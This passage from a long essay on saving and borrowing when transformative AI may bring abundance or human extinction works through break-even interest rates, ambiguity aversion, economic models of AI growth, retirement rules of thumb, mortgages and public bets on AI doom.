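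This is precautionary saving, which arises because a loss raises marginal utility by more than an equal gain lowers it. Suppose someone who spends 10,000 today has an equal chance of spending 5,000 or 15,000 when the loan falls due. Their average spending is unchanged, but with η at 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much as today in the poor future and 0.44 times as much in the rich one. The average is 2.2, so a unit saved does more than twice as much good as it would if they were certain to have 10,000. Someone whose marginal utility fell in a straight line as spending rose would still dislike risk, but the two outcomes would cancel out and the uncertainty would give them no extra reason to save.

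If 10 percentage points of probability move from ordinary growth to extinction, the cost of repaying a unit in those cases falls from 0.55 to zero, and the break-even rate rises from 7.5 to 8.6 per cent. If the same 10 points move to a survivable catastrophe, the cost rises from 0.55 to 4, which lowers the break-even rate. Someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 30 per cent therefore can't tell whether to borrow or save without also estimating how likely debtors and creditors are to survive it.

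With η at 2, a catastrophe probability of about 8 per cent, taken from the probability of ordinary growth, brings the break-even rate back to the 4 per cent that applies when ordinary growth is certain. If the catastrophe left the borrower with only a quarter of today's spending, a probability of less than 2 per cent would be enough.

However, the reversal depends on the curvature, η. With η at 1, moving 10 points to the milder catastrophe lowers the break-even rate from 6.0 to 4.5 per cent, still well above the 2.5 per cent that applies when ordinary growth is certain. In this example, the catastrophe outweighs abundance and doom together only if η exceeds about 1.8. Someone who rejects the reversal could therefore argue that such disasters are rarer or milder than the example assumes, or that people mind poverty less than an η of 2 implies.

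The poorest future also caps the loan. With this kind of utility, marginal utility rises without limit as spending approaches zero, so the borrower should never owe more than they could repay in any future they consider possible, however unlikely, unless bankruptcy would cancel the debt.

### When the probabilities are unknown

Nobody knows the true probabilities, and Soares and Schrager evidently disagree by much more than ten points. *Precautionary Saving and Ambiguity* explains that under expected utility, the standard theory of choice, a person unsure which of several sets of probabilities is right combines them into one. Suppose the borrower gives equal weight to two estimates of the chance of a survivable catastrophe, zero and 10 per cent. They should act as if the chance were 5 per cent, which gives a break-even rate of 5.0 per cent. This is below 5.4 per cent, the midpoint of the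 two estimates' break-even rates of 7.5 and 3.4 per cent, because the calculation averages discount factors rather than the rates.

Rendall argues for weighing every estimate instead of picking a favourite and ignoring the rest. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in experts who put the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent, and 10 per cent confident in one who puts it at 5 per cent, should use the weighted average, 1.4 per cent. He also repeats Weitzman's analogy of two equally credible advisers, one of whom says a house needs full fire insurance while the other says such houses rarely burn down. The owner should not toss a coin between them, because wrongly going without insurance could cost far more than wrongly buying it. A borrower who hears conflicting estimates of catastrophe is in much the same position.

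Many people do not treat unknown probabilities this way. Daniel Ellsberg proposed a thought experiment with two urns. The first holds 30 red, 30 black and 30 yellow balls. The second holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Later experiments confirmed that most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they bet on black or against it. No single estimate of the number of black balls in the second urn can justify both choices. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds ambiguity aversion.

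In Gierlinger and Gollier's model, an ambiguity-averse person calculates their expected utility under each plausible set of probabilities, then puts extra weight on the sets where it is lowest. Someone extremely averse to ambiguity considers only the worst set, which is called the max-min rule. With growth of about 2 per cent a year and moderate uncertainty about its trend, the model gives an interest rate on thirty-year payments of 4.98 per cent for someone neutral about ambiguity, 2.73 per cent with moderate aversion and 0.48 per cent with strong aversion. Gierlinger and Gollier consider both levels of aversion consistent with experiments in which people give up about a tenth of a bet's expected value to avoid unknown odds.

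But Gierlinger and Gollier also show that ambiguity aversion does not always lower the rate. It reliably encourages saving only if an extra unit of consumption is worth most under the estimates with the lowest expected utility. This is usually true of poverty, but not of extinction, which most people would consider terrible even though money would have no value in it.

| Break-even rate with η = 2 | Under the two estimates | Equal credence in both | Worst case only |
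|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survivable catastrophe is 0% or 10% | 7.5% or 3.4% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Chance of extinction is 10% or 30% | 6.6% or 8.6% | 7.5% | 8.6% |

In each row, ordinary growth makes up the difference between the two estimates. Under the worst-case rule, someone unsure about the probability of survivable catastrophe should save more, and someone unsure about the probability of extinction should borrow more. If both probabilities are uncertain, they must also decide how bad extinction is compared with living in poverty. Expected utility doesn't require this comparison for a loan, because only the value of money in each future matters. Despite seeming cautious, the worst-case rule could lead someone who regards extinction as the worst outcome to borrow and then be ruined by a catastrophe they survive.

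There is some evidence that people who are unsure of their own survival behave this way. In *Determinants and Life-Cycle Effects of Survival Ambiguity*, Daminato and Gemmo (2025) asked 12,833 American adults to estimate their chance of survival and to say how likely they thought different chances were. Respondents whose answers were more spread out saved less of their income, even after allowing for differences in health, education and attitudes to risk. For planned saving, the relationship was strong among people averse to ambiguity (a coefficient of −0.109) and close to zero among the rest (−0.009). For past saving, the two coefficients were closer, at −0.106 and −0.068. Daminato and Gemmo explain the pattern with a model in which ambiguity-averse people give less weight to their chance of survival.

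The survey shows a correlation, and it concerns ordinary death, which still leaves heirs to save for. Expecting human extinction might therefore discourage saving more than expecting one's own death does. But people may not think about humanity's survival the way they think about their own.

### Waiting to learn

A borrower who is unsure of the probabilities could also wait for better information. Suppose they can borrow 100 for twenty years at 4 per cent, so that they will owe 223, and still consider a zero and a 10 per cent chance of survivable catastrophe equally likely. If the chance is zero, repaying reduces their wellbeing by as much as spending 50 today would raise it, so they gain 50 overall. If it is 10 per cent, the reduction is equivalent to spending 113 today, so they lose 13. Borrowing at once therefore brings an average gain of about 19.

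If they could find out which estimate is right before taking the loan, they would borrow only in the good case, for an average gain of 25. Waiting means they enjoy the money later and might die before they get it, but it is worthwhile as long as these drawbacks reduce the value of that gain by less than about a quarter. Gollier and Weitzman's model doesn't let people wait, because they have to decide just before they learn the true interest rate.

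Waiting is most valuable when a decision is hard to undo. Chow and colleagues mention a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of a new technology that might cause a disaster short of extinction. If society cannot reverse the technology's adoption, it should adopt it gradually and see what happens. Borrowing to spend is also hard to undo, because the borrower cannot get the money back if the outlook worsens. Someone who keeps saving can still spend the money later if the outlook improves, though under abundance it would be worth much less to them.

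Waiting is less useful if lenders get the same news as the borrower, because they might stop offering the 4 per cent loan after good news. A borrower could instead take a fixed-rate loan now, keep the money in savings and repay it early if the news is bad. They would pay the difference between the loan rate and their savings rate while they waited, plus any charge for early repayment.

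## Does faster growth always make saving less worthwhile?

The calculations so far assume that AI abundance makes the borrower richer, that repayment is less of a burden to a richer borrower, and that AI does not raise the return on savings. Economists have questioned all three assumptions, and some of their models weaken or reverse the argument that abundance favors borrowing. Those models barely affect the argument from extinction, so abundance and extinction no longer lead to the same advice.

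### Goods that don't exist yet

The standard model treats consumption as a single quantity, as if a person ten times richer had ten times as much of the same things. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Each extra horse adds less to its owner's wellbeing, which never rises above a certain ceiling however many horses the owner has. Trammell thinks a middle-class American today is already above that ceiling, thanks to goods such as modern medicine.

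In his model, people spread their spending evenly over a range of products that are poor substitutes for one another, and marginal utility depends on spending per product. If total spending doubles and the range doubles too, people buy the same amount of each product as before, and an extra unit of consumption is worth as much to them as ever. With n for the growth rate of the product range, and the extinction hazard added as before, the break-even interest rate becomes:

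r = ρ + η(g − n) + h

In the benchmark, with ρ at 1 per cent and η at 1, consumption growth of 30 per cent gave a break-even rate of 31 per cent. If the product range grows by 15 per cent a year, the rate falls to 16 per cent. If it grows by 30 per cent, the rate falls to 1 per cent and abundance is no longer a reason to borrow. A 29 per cent hazard with growth of 1 per cent also gave a rate of 31 per cent, but new goods can lower that rate by only one percentage point, the part that came from growth.

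However, subtracting n from the benchmark overstates the effect. Economists estimate η partly from how much people save when they expect to get richer, and those people were also expecting new goods. Trammell shows that ignoring this underestimates η. Suppose the interest rate has been 3 per cent, with ρ at 1 per cent, consumption growing by 2 per cent and the range of products by 1 per cent. The ordinary rule implies that η is 1, while Trammell's implies that it is 2. If AI then raises both growth rates fifteenfold, to 30 and 15 per cent, his rule gives an interest rate of 31 per cent, the same as the ordinary rule. If the range of products kept growing by only 1 per cent, his rule would give 59 per cent. New goods therefore weaken the case for borrowing only if AI adds variety even faster, relative to consumption, than past growth did.

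Trammell thinks that new goods have significantly slowed the fall in marginal utility in the past without reversing it, and his best guess is that marginal utility would also fall in an AI boom. A costly treatment that added decades of healthy life might be an exception, since people could value extra money more once the treatment existed.

New goods are a reason to keep loans small, even if they don't change the break-even rate. According to an abstract of Trammell's work in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), marginal utility can fall steeply at any one date while people still save a lot for later, when there will be more to buy. Someone who borrows now has to spend the money on today's goods. If the true η is 2 rather than 1, the value of each additional unit borrowed falls faster than the benchmark implies.

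The effect of growth on saving also depends on what kind of new good arrives. *New goods and asset prices* (Scanlon, 2019) separates product groups from brands. Growth in the number of product groups raises future marginal utility, which encourages saving and lowers the risk-free interest rate. Uneven progress in brands and quality makes marginal utility more volatile, so investors demand a higher return for holding shares.

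### Better goods at the same price

Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, makes a related argument about quality. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. Decker argues that if AI greatly improved goods while their prices stayed the same, a dollar would buy more wellbeing in the future than it does now, so people would save more and interest rates might fall.

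Whether that follows depends on η. Suppose every good becomes twice as useful while prices and a person's dollar income stay the same. Each dollar buys twice as much, but the person already has, in effect, twice as much of everything. With η at 1, these effects cancel and a dollar is worth the same as before. With η at 0.5 it is worth about 40 per cent more, and with η at 2 it is worth half as much. So Decker's conclusion requires either a low η or improvements that no quantity of the old goods could match, as in Trammell's case.

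The example matters for ordinary loans because Musk expects abundance to come partly through falling prices. If someone's dollar income stays flat while prices fall, they become richer, but each dollar they repay could also have bought more. With η at 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, they break even on a loan at a dollar interest rate of 1 per cent, however fast prices fall. A debt whose repayments fell with prices would suit them much better.

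Some goods may also stay scarce while others become plentiful. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy in which the supply of food grows by 5 per cent a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose supply grows by only 1 per cent a year. As food becomes abundant, people shift nearly all their spending to quartets, and measured economic growth falls towards 1 per cent even though everyone is better off. If η is 2 for each good and ρ is 1 per cent, the break-even rate would eventually be 11 per cent for a loan repaid in food and 3 per cent for a loan repaid in quartets. The rate for an ordinary loan would be close to 3 per cent, because people would repay it by giving up quartets. A borrower who looked only at the goods AI was making cheap would underestimate how much the money they repaid would be worth to them.

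### Keeping up with richer neighbours

People may also care how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Trammell says in his talk that someone whose spending suddenly tripled might have little use for another dollar, but would still be competing with their neighbours if the neighbours' spending had tripled too. He adds that habits can have a similar effect, because people who get used to expensive things go on wanting money.

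If people cared only about this comparison, the case for borrowing would depend on how they made it. If they care about the absolute gap between their own consumption and the average, an extra unit changes that gap by one unit however rich everybody is, so growth that leaves the gap unchanged gives no reason to borrow. But if they care about the ratio, an extra unit matters only a hundredth as much once the average is a hundred times higher. The break-even rate is then ρ + g + h, the same as for someone who ignores the neighbours and has an η of 1, so caring about relative consumption doesn't by itself defeat the argument. The extinction term is the same in both versions, because extinction would also end the neighbours' consumption.

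### When savings earn more

Machines that can do most human work might make capital, such as data centres and robots, much more productive, and savers would then earn a higher return. This would give them a reason to save more, because each unit saved would buy more later. But it would also make them richer in the future, so they could spend more now and still have more later.

The table shows what a person with an income of 100 today should do. The person lives for two periods, faces no risk, has no time preference, and can borrow or save at the same rate. In the first column of results, savings keep their value but earn nothing. In the others, savings and debts both quadruple.

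| Income in the second period | No return, any η | Fourfold return, η = 0.5 | Fourfold return, η = 1 | Fourfold return, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | save 50 | save 80 | save 50 | save 33 |
| 100 | neither | save 75 | save 38 | save 17 |
| 400 | borrow 150 | save 60 | neither | borrow 33 |

For someone with no later income, the effect of a higher return on saving depends on η. If η is below 1, the higher return outweighs the feeling of being richer, and they save more. If η is above 1, the feeling of being richer has the larger effect, and they save less. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel.

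The bottom row shows the person the abundance argument describes, whose income will quadruple. At a zero interest rate, they borrow 150 whatever their η. When the interest rate rises in step with their income, they have no reason to borrow if their η is 1, and they borrow much less even if it is 2. The middle row shows someone in the same economy whose income doesn't grow, and they save at every η shown.

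If this person could still borrow at the old rate after returns rose, borrowing would be profitable in every row. But they would do best to invest the money first, whereas popular versions of the argument recommend spending it.

A high interest rate therefore doesn't prove that people are saving less. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes how optimism about AI increases demand for investment, which raises the real interest rate, while owners of capital postpone consumption to fund that investment. Chow and colleagues note that faster growth increases both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall, again depending on η.

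### A race to own AI labour

The argument so far has assumed that everyone shares in the growth. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) asks what people would do beforehand if AI took over all human work and the wages went to whoever owned the AI. When the technology arrives in the model, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year, and each household receives a permanent share of AI labour that depends on how much capital it owns at that point, not counting bonds. In the baseline, a household with 10 per cent more capital than average gets 10 per cent more AI labour than average.

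Nobody in the model knows when AI will arrive. Maresca uses two sets of forecasts, one from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and one from the forecasting site Metaculus, which gives a higher probability of AI arriving in the next few years. He compares the baseline with a version in which every household gets an equal share of AI labour and so has nothing to compete for.

| Real interest rate in the first year, per cent | One-year loan | Thirty-year loan |
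|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast, equal shares | 3.1 | 7.2 |
| Cotra's forecast, shares follow wealth | 9.9 | 12.2 |
| Metaculus forecast, equal shares | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Metaculus forecast, shares follow wealth | 16.3 | 12.5 |

With equal shares, households behave as the argument for borrowing predicts. For the first five to twelve years, they consume more than the economy produces by running down its capital. With competition, they initially save about 80 per cent of output. One-year interest rates still rise to about 10–16 per cent, because bonds must compete with capital that may bring a share of all future wages. At a lower rate, households would borrow without limit to buy more capital.

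Maresca compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma. Every household saves to get ahead of the others, but they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so none gets ahead. They would all be better off if they could agree to save less. He concedes that saving 80 per cent is extreme and that real-world obstacles would probably moderate it.

One reason it is so high is that a share of the economy, unlike a fixed debt, grows with the economy. Repaying 150 barely affects a person's wellbeing once they are a hundred times richer. But if they gave up an investment of 100 that would also have grown a hundredfold, they have lost 10,000. With η at 1, that reduces their wellbeing as much as losing 100 today would. With η at 2, it reduces it only as much as losing 1 today. Maresca sets η at 1, so a permanent share of wages keeps nearly all its value to a household however rich everyone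 becomes. Skipping a pension contribution is therefore equivalent to borrowing only if the pension would have earned the loan's interest rate. If the pension would have kept pace with an AI boom, the loss could be much larger.

### Fast growth with a safe rate near zero

A year later, Maresca reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the model described earlier, in which the safe rate falls to near zero despite 11 per cent growth. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6 per cent to over 20 per cent, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution. Capital therefore earns a high return even though safe savings earn almost nothing.

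The difference lies mainly in what people can buy. In the 2025 model, all households are alike and can buy the capital that brings a share of AI labour. In the newer one, some people live on their wages and cannot invest in risky capital. These workers increase their savings "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power", according to a passage from the paper quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. Because they can save only in safe assets, their extra saving pushes the safe rate down. Owners of capital could borrow this money cheaply and invest it, but they would take on more risk, and the large premium shows how much they want to be paid for doing so.

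Maresca writes that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", and he doesn't think the second result refutes the first. The papers predict different interest rates, but in both, people who could lose their wages to AI respond by saving more. Whether the extra saving raises or lowers the rate depends on whether these people can compete for the capital that will replace them.

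The truth could easily lie between the two. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe rate rises by only half a point, while the equity premium rises by about 3 points. They set aversion to uneven consumption at the equivalent of η = 1 and risk aversion at 3, so people care more about the danger of a bad outcome than the simple rule allows. Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, which is at least compatible with the lower end of the range.

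Unlike the workers in Maresca's newer model, many real workers can buy shares in listed AI companies, but those shares might not protect them fully. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents largely wrote to Chen's specification, assumes that a leap in AI raises total consumption by 50 per cent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. With the paper's curvature of 4, an extra unit of consumption is then worth about three times as much to the household as before.

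Much of the gain in this model goes to founders' stakes and other private holdings that households cannot buy, including stakes in firms that don't exist yet. Households buy listed AI shares as a partial hedge. If the yearly chance of such a leap is 1 per cent, the ratio of price to dividends is roughly twice as high for those shares as for others. A higher risk of extinction narrows the gap, because the hedge protects households against poverty only if they survive.

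### Borrowers and savers

An increase of 50 per cent is far short of AI abundance, but the arithmetic is the same for larger increases. If output rises a hundredfold and a household's share of it falls to less than a hundredth of what it was, the household is poorer. In the earlier break-even rate calculation, this future would count as a survivable catastrophe for that household, despite the boom in total output.

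People have the strongest reason to borrow if their own income will rise with AI but they can't spend it yet. The clearest example is an employee of an AI company who holds a large number of shares but isn't allowed to sell them. Someone with a dependable legal claim to a fixed fraction of AI output would be in the same position, even with no savings. Musk's "universal high income" might create such a claim, but nobody can sensibly borrow against that claim until it exists.

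People who own little and live on wages that AI could replace have reason to save, even if they are certain that abundance is coming. Musk's advice about retirement would be most dangerous for them.

A little capital might be enough to move someone from the second group to the first. Suppose a worker gets 99 per cent of their income from wages and 1 per cent from investments. If AI ends the wages and multiplies the investment income a hundredfold, the worker is exactly as well off as before. If 10 per cent had come from investments, they would be about ten times richer, and would have good reason to spend more beforehand. A worker with no investments would have only what the government or other people gave them. The first savings are therefore worth far more than later ones, but only if they keep pace with the economy. Chen's private holdings are a reason to doubt that ordinary shares would.

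A worker who expects abundance to leave them poorer has a reason to save, while the risk of doom is still a reason to borrow. Suppose they expect their spending to halve over twenty years if humanity survives, with ρ at 1 per cent and η at 1. Without extinction risk, their break-even rate on a twenty-year loan is about −2.5 per cent, so they should save even at a slight loss. If they also see a 50 per cent chance of extinction before the loan falls due, the rate rises to 1 per cent, and they should still save at any real return above that.

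## How far should one person change their saving and borrowing?

A person can use a break-even interest rate to decide whether to bring a little spending forward, but not how much. The amount depends on how quickly the benefit of each extra dollar falls as they spend more. Most people could find a good use for the first thousand dollars they took out of a pension, but would struggle to find a use for the last thousand that was worth being unable to heat their home in old age.

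### Saving X per cent as much

In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Denkenberger (2025) suggested a rule of thumb in which people multiply what they would save in a normal world by their estimate of the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire. Someone who would normally save 10,000 a year, and who gives AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving before retirement, would save 5,000. Denkenberger meant this as a middle course between some people's advice to save nothing and others' advice to save more than usual.

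The rule ignores marginal utility. If AI doesn't arrive, people who halved their saving will be poor in retirement, when each unit they failed to save would have been worth more to them than usual. Suppose a person divides a fixed sum between now and retirement, earns no interest, and thinks their savings will matter with probability p. If they save a share s, the last unit saved should add as much expected wellbeing as the last unit spent:

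(1 − s)^(−η) = p × s^(−η), so s ÷ (1 − s) = p^(1/η)

When p is 100 per cent, they save half, which is the normal amount. When p is 50 per cent and η is 1, they save a third, or 67 per cent of the normal amount. If p stays at 50 per cent but η is 2, they save 83 per cent of the normal amount.

| Chance that savings matter (and the rule's answer) | Best saving, η = 0.5 | Best saving, η = 1 | Best saving, η = 2 |
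|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% of normal | 95% | 97% |
| 75% | 72% | 86% | 93% |
| 50% | 40% | 67% | 83% |
| 25% | 12% | 40% | 67% |
| 10% | 2% | 18% | 48% |

Someone who followed the rule at 50 per cent would spend three times as much now as in retirement. Those odds justify a ratio of only two to one if η is 1, and 1.4 to one if η is 2. The rule would be right for a person with an η of about 0.6, near the bottom of the range economists use.

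The model makes the rule look worse than it would in real life, because it assumes retirement lasts as long as working life. With forty years of work and twenty of retirement, the best amounts at 50 per cent fall to 60 per cent of normal when η is 1 and 78 per cent when η is 2.

A state pension further reduces how much someone should save. If it will pay the person in the two-period model 30 per cent of the sum they have to divide now, in a normal world they would save 35 per cent of that sum to spend equally in both periods. With p at 50 per cent and η at 1, they should save only about 13 per cent, which is 38 per cent of the normal amount and less than the rule allows. If p were below 30 per cent, they should save nothing. Soares, who puts nothing into his retirement account, may therefore be acting sensibly on his own beliefs. With η at 2, however, saving nothing would make sense only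 if p were below 9 per cent.

Denkenberger sets p to the chance that transformative AI does not arrive, but savings would also matter if it arrived and took a person's wages without giving them a share of the gains. Someone who puts those two chances at 50 and 15 per cent should add them and use 65 per cent for p. With η at 1 and no pension, they should then save 79 per cent of the normal amount. Denkenberger makes an exception for people whose jobs AI may soon automate. He thinks savings are more valuable to them, and the flexibility to change course even more so. His early calculations also suggested saving somewhat more than the rule allows, but he expected most of his readers to be young enough to reconsider later.

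He makes another exception for generous employer pension matching. If an employer matches a contribution in full, the worker gives up one unit now for two later. At zero interest, a worker who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that savings will matter would break even if they were already going to spend as much in retirement as they do now, and would gain if they were going to spend less.

These percentages all assume that the person was already saving a sensible amount. Fortune (2026) reported a survey in which fewer than half of respondents could cover a $2,000 expense from their savings. The rest have nothing to cut. Their first savings would protect them against a broken boiler or a lost job next year, long before the dates most forecasts give for abundance or doom.

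### Five million dollars and five years

The same arithmetic applies to people who already have money and could spend it faster. Readers of Chow and colleagues' essay argued about an example in which Alice thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the Earth will explode tomorrow. Bob offers her $1 million today in return for her $1.5 million holiday home the day after tomorrow. Her expected loss is $750,000, so her expected net gain is $250,000. The reader who invented the example thought she should refuse, because if the world ends she dies with or without the money, and if it doesn't she is $500,000 poorer. Card players call this reasoning "playing to your outs", which means assuming that the cards you need will come, because otherwise nothing you do matters.

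This reasoning is based only on what Alice has left at the end and leaves out anything she enjoys before then. It is nearly right here only because she has one day to enjoy $1 million.

Another commenter gave Alice more time. In this version, she has $5 million in savings and future income, which she plans to spend at $100,000 a year for fifty years. She then learns that there is a 50 per cent chance of the world ending in five years. The commenter set the interest rate at zero and η at 1, and tried a plan in which she spends $550,000 a year for five years and, if she survives, $50,000 a year afterwards. Compared with changing nothing, this plan is as bad for her as a 23 per cent cut in spending every year. The best plan is to spend about $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year afterwards. Its benefit over changing nothing is about the same as that of a 3 per cent rise in yearly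 spending.

The gain is small because each extra dollar is worth less to Alice as she spends more. The first dollar she brings forward reduces her expected wellbeing later by only 50 cents, so she gains 50 cents. Once she is spending $182,000 a year, another dollar is worth only 55 cents to her, and giving it up later also loses her 55 cents on average, because she will be poorer then. By that point she has moved $409,000, for a gain worth about $84,000. The gain would have been about $205,000 if every dollar had been as useful as the first.

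Interest reduces Alice's gain further. If each dollar she brought forward cost her $1.25 later, her gain would fall by half, to about 1.5 per cent a year. A real interest rate of only 0.9 per cent would raise the cost that much, because the extra spending comes, on average, about twenty-five years before the spending she gives up.

Much larger changes make sense for someone who is nearly certain of doom.

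| Chance that the world ends in year five | Best yearly spending before | Best yearly spending after | Equivalent rise in yearly spending, η = 1 | The same with η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $110,000 | $99,000 | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 50% | $182,000 | $91,000 | 3% | 1.4% |
| 90% | $526,000 | $53,000 | 77% | 28% |

The spending columns assume that η is 1. Spending $550,000 a year is about right for someone who is 91 per cent sure of extinction. The argument for spending early gets the direction right at 50 per cent but greatly overstates the effect, which is only that large at around 90 per cent.

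Some people say they are that sure. *You can't really bet on doom* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's account of a computer science professor who told a festival audience that there was a 99 per cent chance of AI making humanity extinct within about ten years. When Bloom asked whether he saved for retirement or for his children's education, the professor avoided the question. Under the model, someone 99 per cent sure should spend a hundred times as much a year before the expected date as after it if η is 1, and ten times as much if η is 2.

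*You can't really bet on doom* gives social pressure as the main reason people who expect doom live normally. Someone who has emptied a pension to pay for a farewell tour and a bunker will struggle to persuade funders or policymakers. The paper also cites research finding that people who learn they are dying change their non-medical spending very little. This is only weak evidence about how people would act if they expected human extinction, because a dying person may be too ill to enjoy much and usually has heirs. But it does suggest that ordinary spending habits are poor evidence of what somebody believes.

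### The Italy trip

*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at nearly all mental work) is a 2026 list of advice. It begins by telling readers to take the family trip to Italy they have been putting off, and gives both abundance and doom as reasons.

In the discussion of *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a reader objected that $1,000 invested today might be worth $1 million in 2040, when there could be far better things to buy. Whether that is a reason to stay at home depends on η and on whether the investor's other income grows as fast as the investment. The author replied that most people have no investment with an expected return that high, that time would replace money as the main limit on what people could enjoy, and that governments might restrict what old wealth could buy. The author also doubted that having $107,500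 rather than $100,000 invested when growth took off would measurably change a person's share of distant resources.

The advice applies only to people in their twenties and thirties who are saving for a retirement much like one in 2026, and it still includes keeping an emergency fund.

One trip costs little compared with a lifetime's saving, and it comes first on the list because it is the best use of the money; a tenth trip would be a much worse one. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, agrees with doing the most important things early, but warns that living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a day, a week or perhaps a month, and then feels empty. Denkenberger is less keen on hurrying, because if AI goes well most such experiences will become easier and cheaper. That reasoning applies to visiting Italy, but not to visiting it with an eighty-year-old parent,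 who may not be able to go later.

### Large debts and mortgages

Mowshowitz thinks AI will very likely destroy everything of value if people build AGI soon. Even so, when asked whether to take on a lot of debt intending never to repay it, he answers "No, except for a mortgage."

Part of his reasoning is about timing. Someone who borrows money due in 2033, and intends to repay it if the world still exists, has to start preparing now, so they have little more to spend than before. If they don't prepare, they will be in serious trouble if the world ends after the loan is due. Mowshowitz applies this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who co-founded the institute Soares now leads. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky thinks AGI is all but inevitable by 2050 and will almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who was certain in 2023 that they would die by 2050, but thought each year until then equally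 likely, would still have given themselves a 63 per cent chance of living to repay a ten-year loan.

Repayment might also come due at the worst time, shortly before the money could have made a difference. Mowshowitz sees the ability to borrow as a limited resource that people should keep in reserve. Besides, few lenders would offer ordinary people the loan the argument calls for, which is unsecured and mostly repaid after fifteen or more years. One commenter on Chow and colleagues' essay could think of only some student loans that came close.

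His other reasons concern the time before the debt is due. People who are not ready for a normal future worry about it, and their families and colleagues live with the consequences. They may also find it harder to admit that they were wrong about AI, because being wrong would cost them so much money. The standard model leaves out these effects, since in it a debt does no harm until the borrower repays it.

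He also advises people to keep building up most of the assets they would have built up anyway. In the United States, they can empty a retirement account early for a penalty of 10 per cent plus tax, which he estimates takes about a week. After a few years, the account's tax advantages outweigh the penalty. People who save can therefore still spend everything once doom looks close, provided they have a week's warning.

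The exception for mortgages is a large one, because a mortgage is the biggest loan most people ever take. Mowshowitz thinks locking in a long loan at a fixed rate is good if the world may be about to change dramatically. He took a thirty-year mortgage at 2.5 per cent in 2021, though mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. On a $100,000 loan with those terms, the borrower pays about $47,000 over the first ten years and still owes about $75,000. If the world ended then, they would have paid less than half of what they borrowed. If AI instead pushed up interest rates, they could earn a higher rate on their savings than they paid on the loan. If nothing unusual happened, they would have a house with a cheap mortgage.

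Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, similarly pairs long-term, fixed-rate debt with large savings, which he recommends as protection against a collapse in wages. A person who follows both parts of this advice has more debt but also more assets, and can repay the loan if AI falls short of expectations, unlike someone who borrows the same amount for holidays.

Whether a loan is worth taking depends on its interest rate. In the earlier twenty-year example, the break-even real rate was 6.0 per cent with η at 1, and 3.4 per cent with η at 2 and a 10 per cent chance of a survivable catastrophe. A mortgage at a real rate of 1 or 2 per cent is below both figures, while credit card rates are above them. But even a cheap mortgage has monthly payments, and a worker who lost their job to AI in the third year could also lose the house.

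### Bets on the end of the world

An ordinary bet on extinction is useless to the person who expects it, because they would not be alive to collect. Garett Jones (2012), on the economics site Econlib, proposed what he called an "uninsurance policy", in which the pessimist gets the money at the start and pays it back with interest only if disaster doesn't happen. Jones suggested that a person might receive $1 and owe $2 after twelve years if they could offer security, or perhaps $4 if they could not, which amounts to interest of about 6 or 12 per cent a year.

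In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that nobody controls has ended the world before 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, so Yudkowsky would owe the money even after a catastrophe that some people survived.

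Doubling in thirteen years is a real return of about 5.5 per cent a year, and Caplan saw the bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. It hardly differs financially. A bank loan of $100 at 6 per cent for thirteen years would have cost Yudkowsky $213, which is less than the bet's inflation-adjusted $200 repayment if inflation averages even 1 per cent a year.

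Yudkowsky gave a different motive for the bet, saying he wanted to use Caplan's luck to keep the world in existence. Caplan kept winning his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two large ones in 2016. Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a firm view about the date.

Later bets had much steeper terms. In 2024, Greg Colbourn bet Vasco Grilo that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and would probably be fatal, while Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, and Colbourn will owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027 (Grilo, 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*). Caplan (2026) announced a smaller bet with Colbourn in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*.

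| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if people survive, before inflation | Real interest rate | Chance of extinction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 to 2030 | $100 | $200 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 to end of 2027 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 to 2030 | $250 | $500 | at least 19% | 46% |

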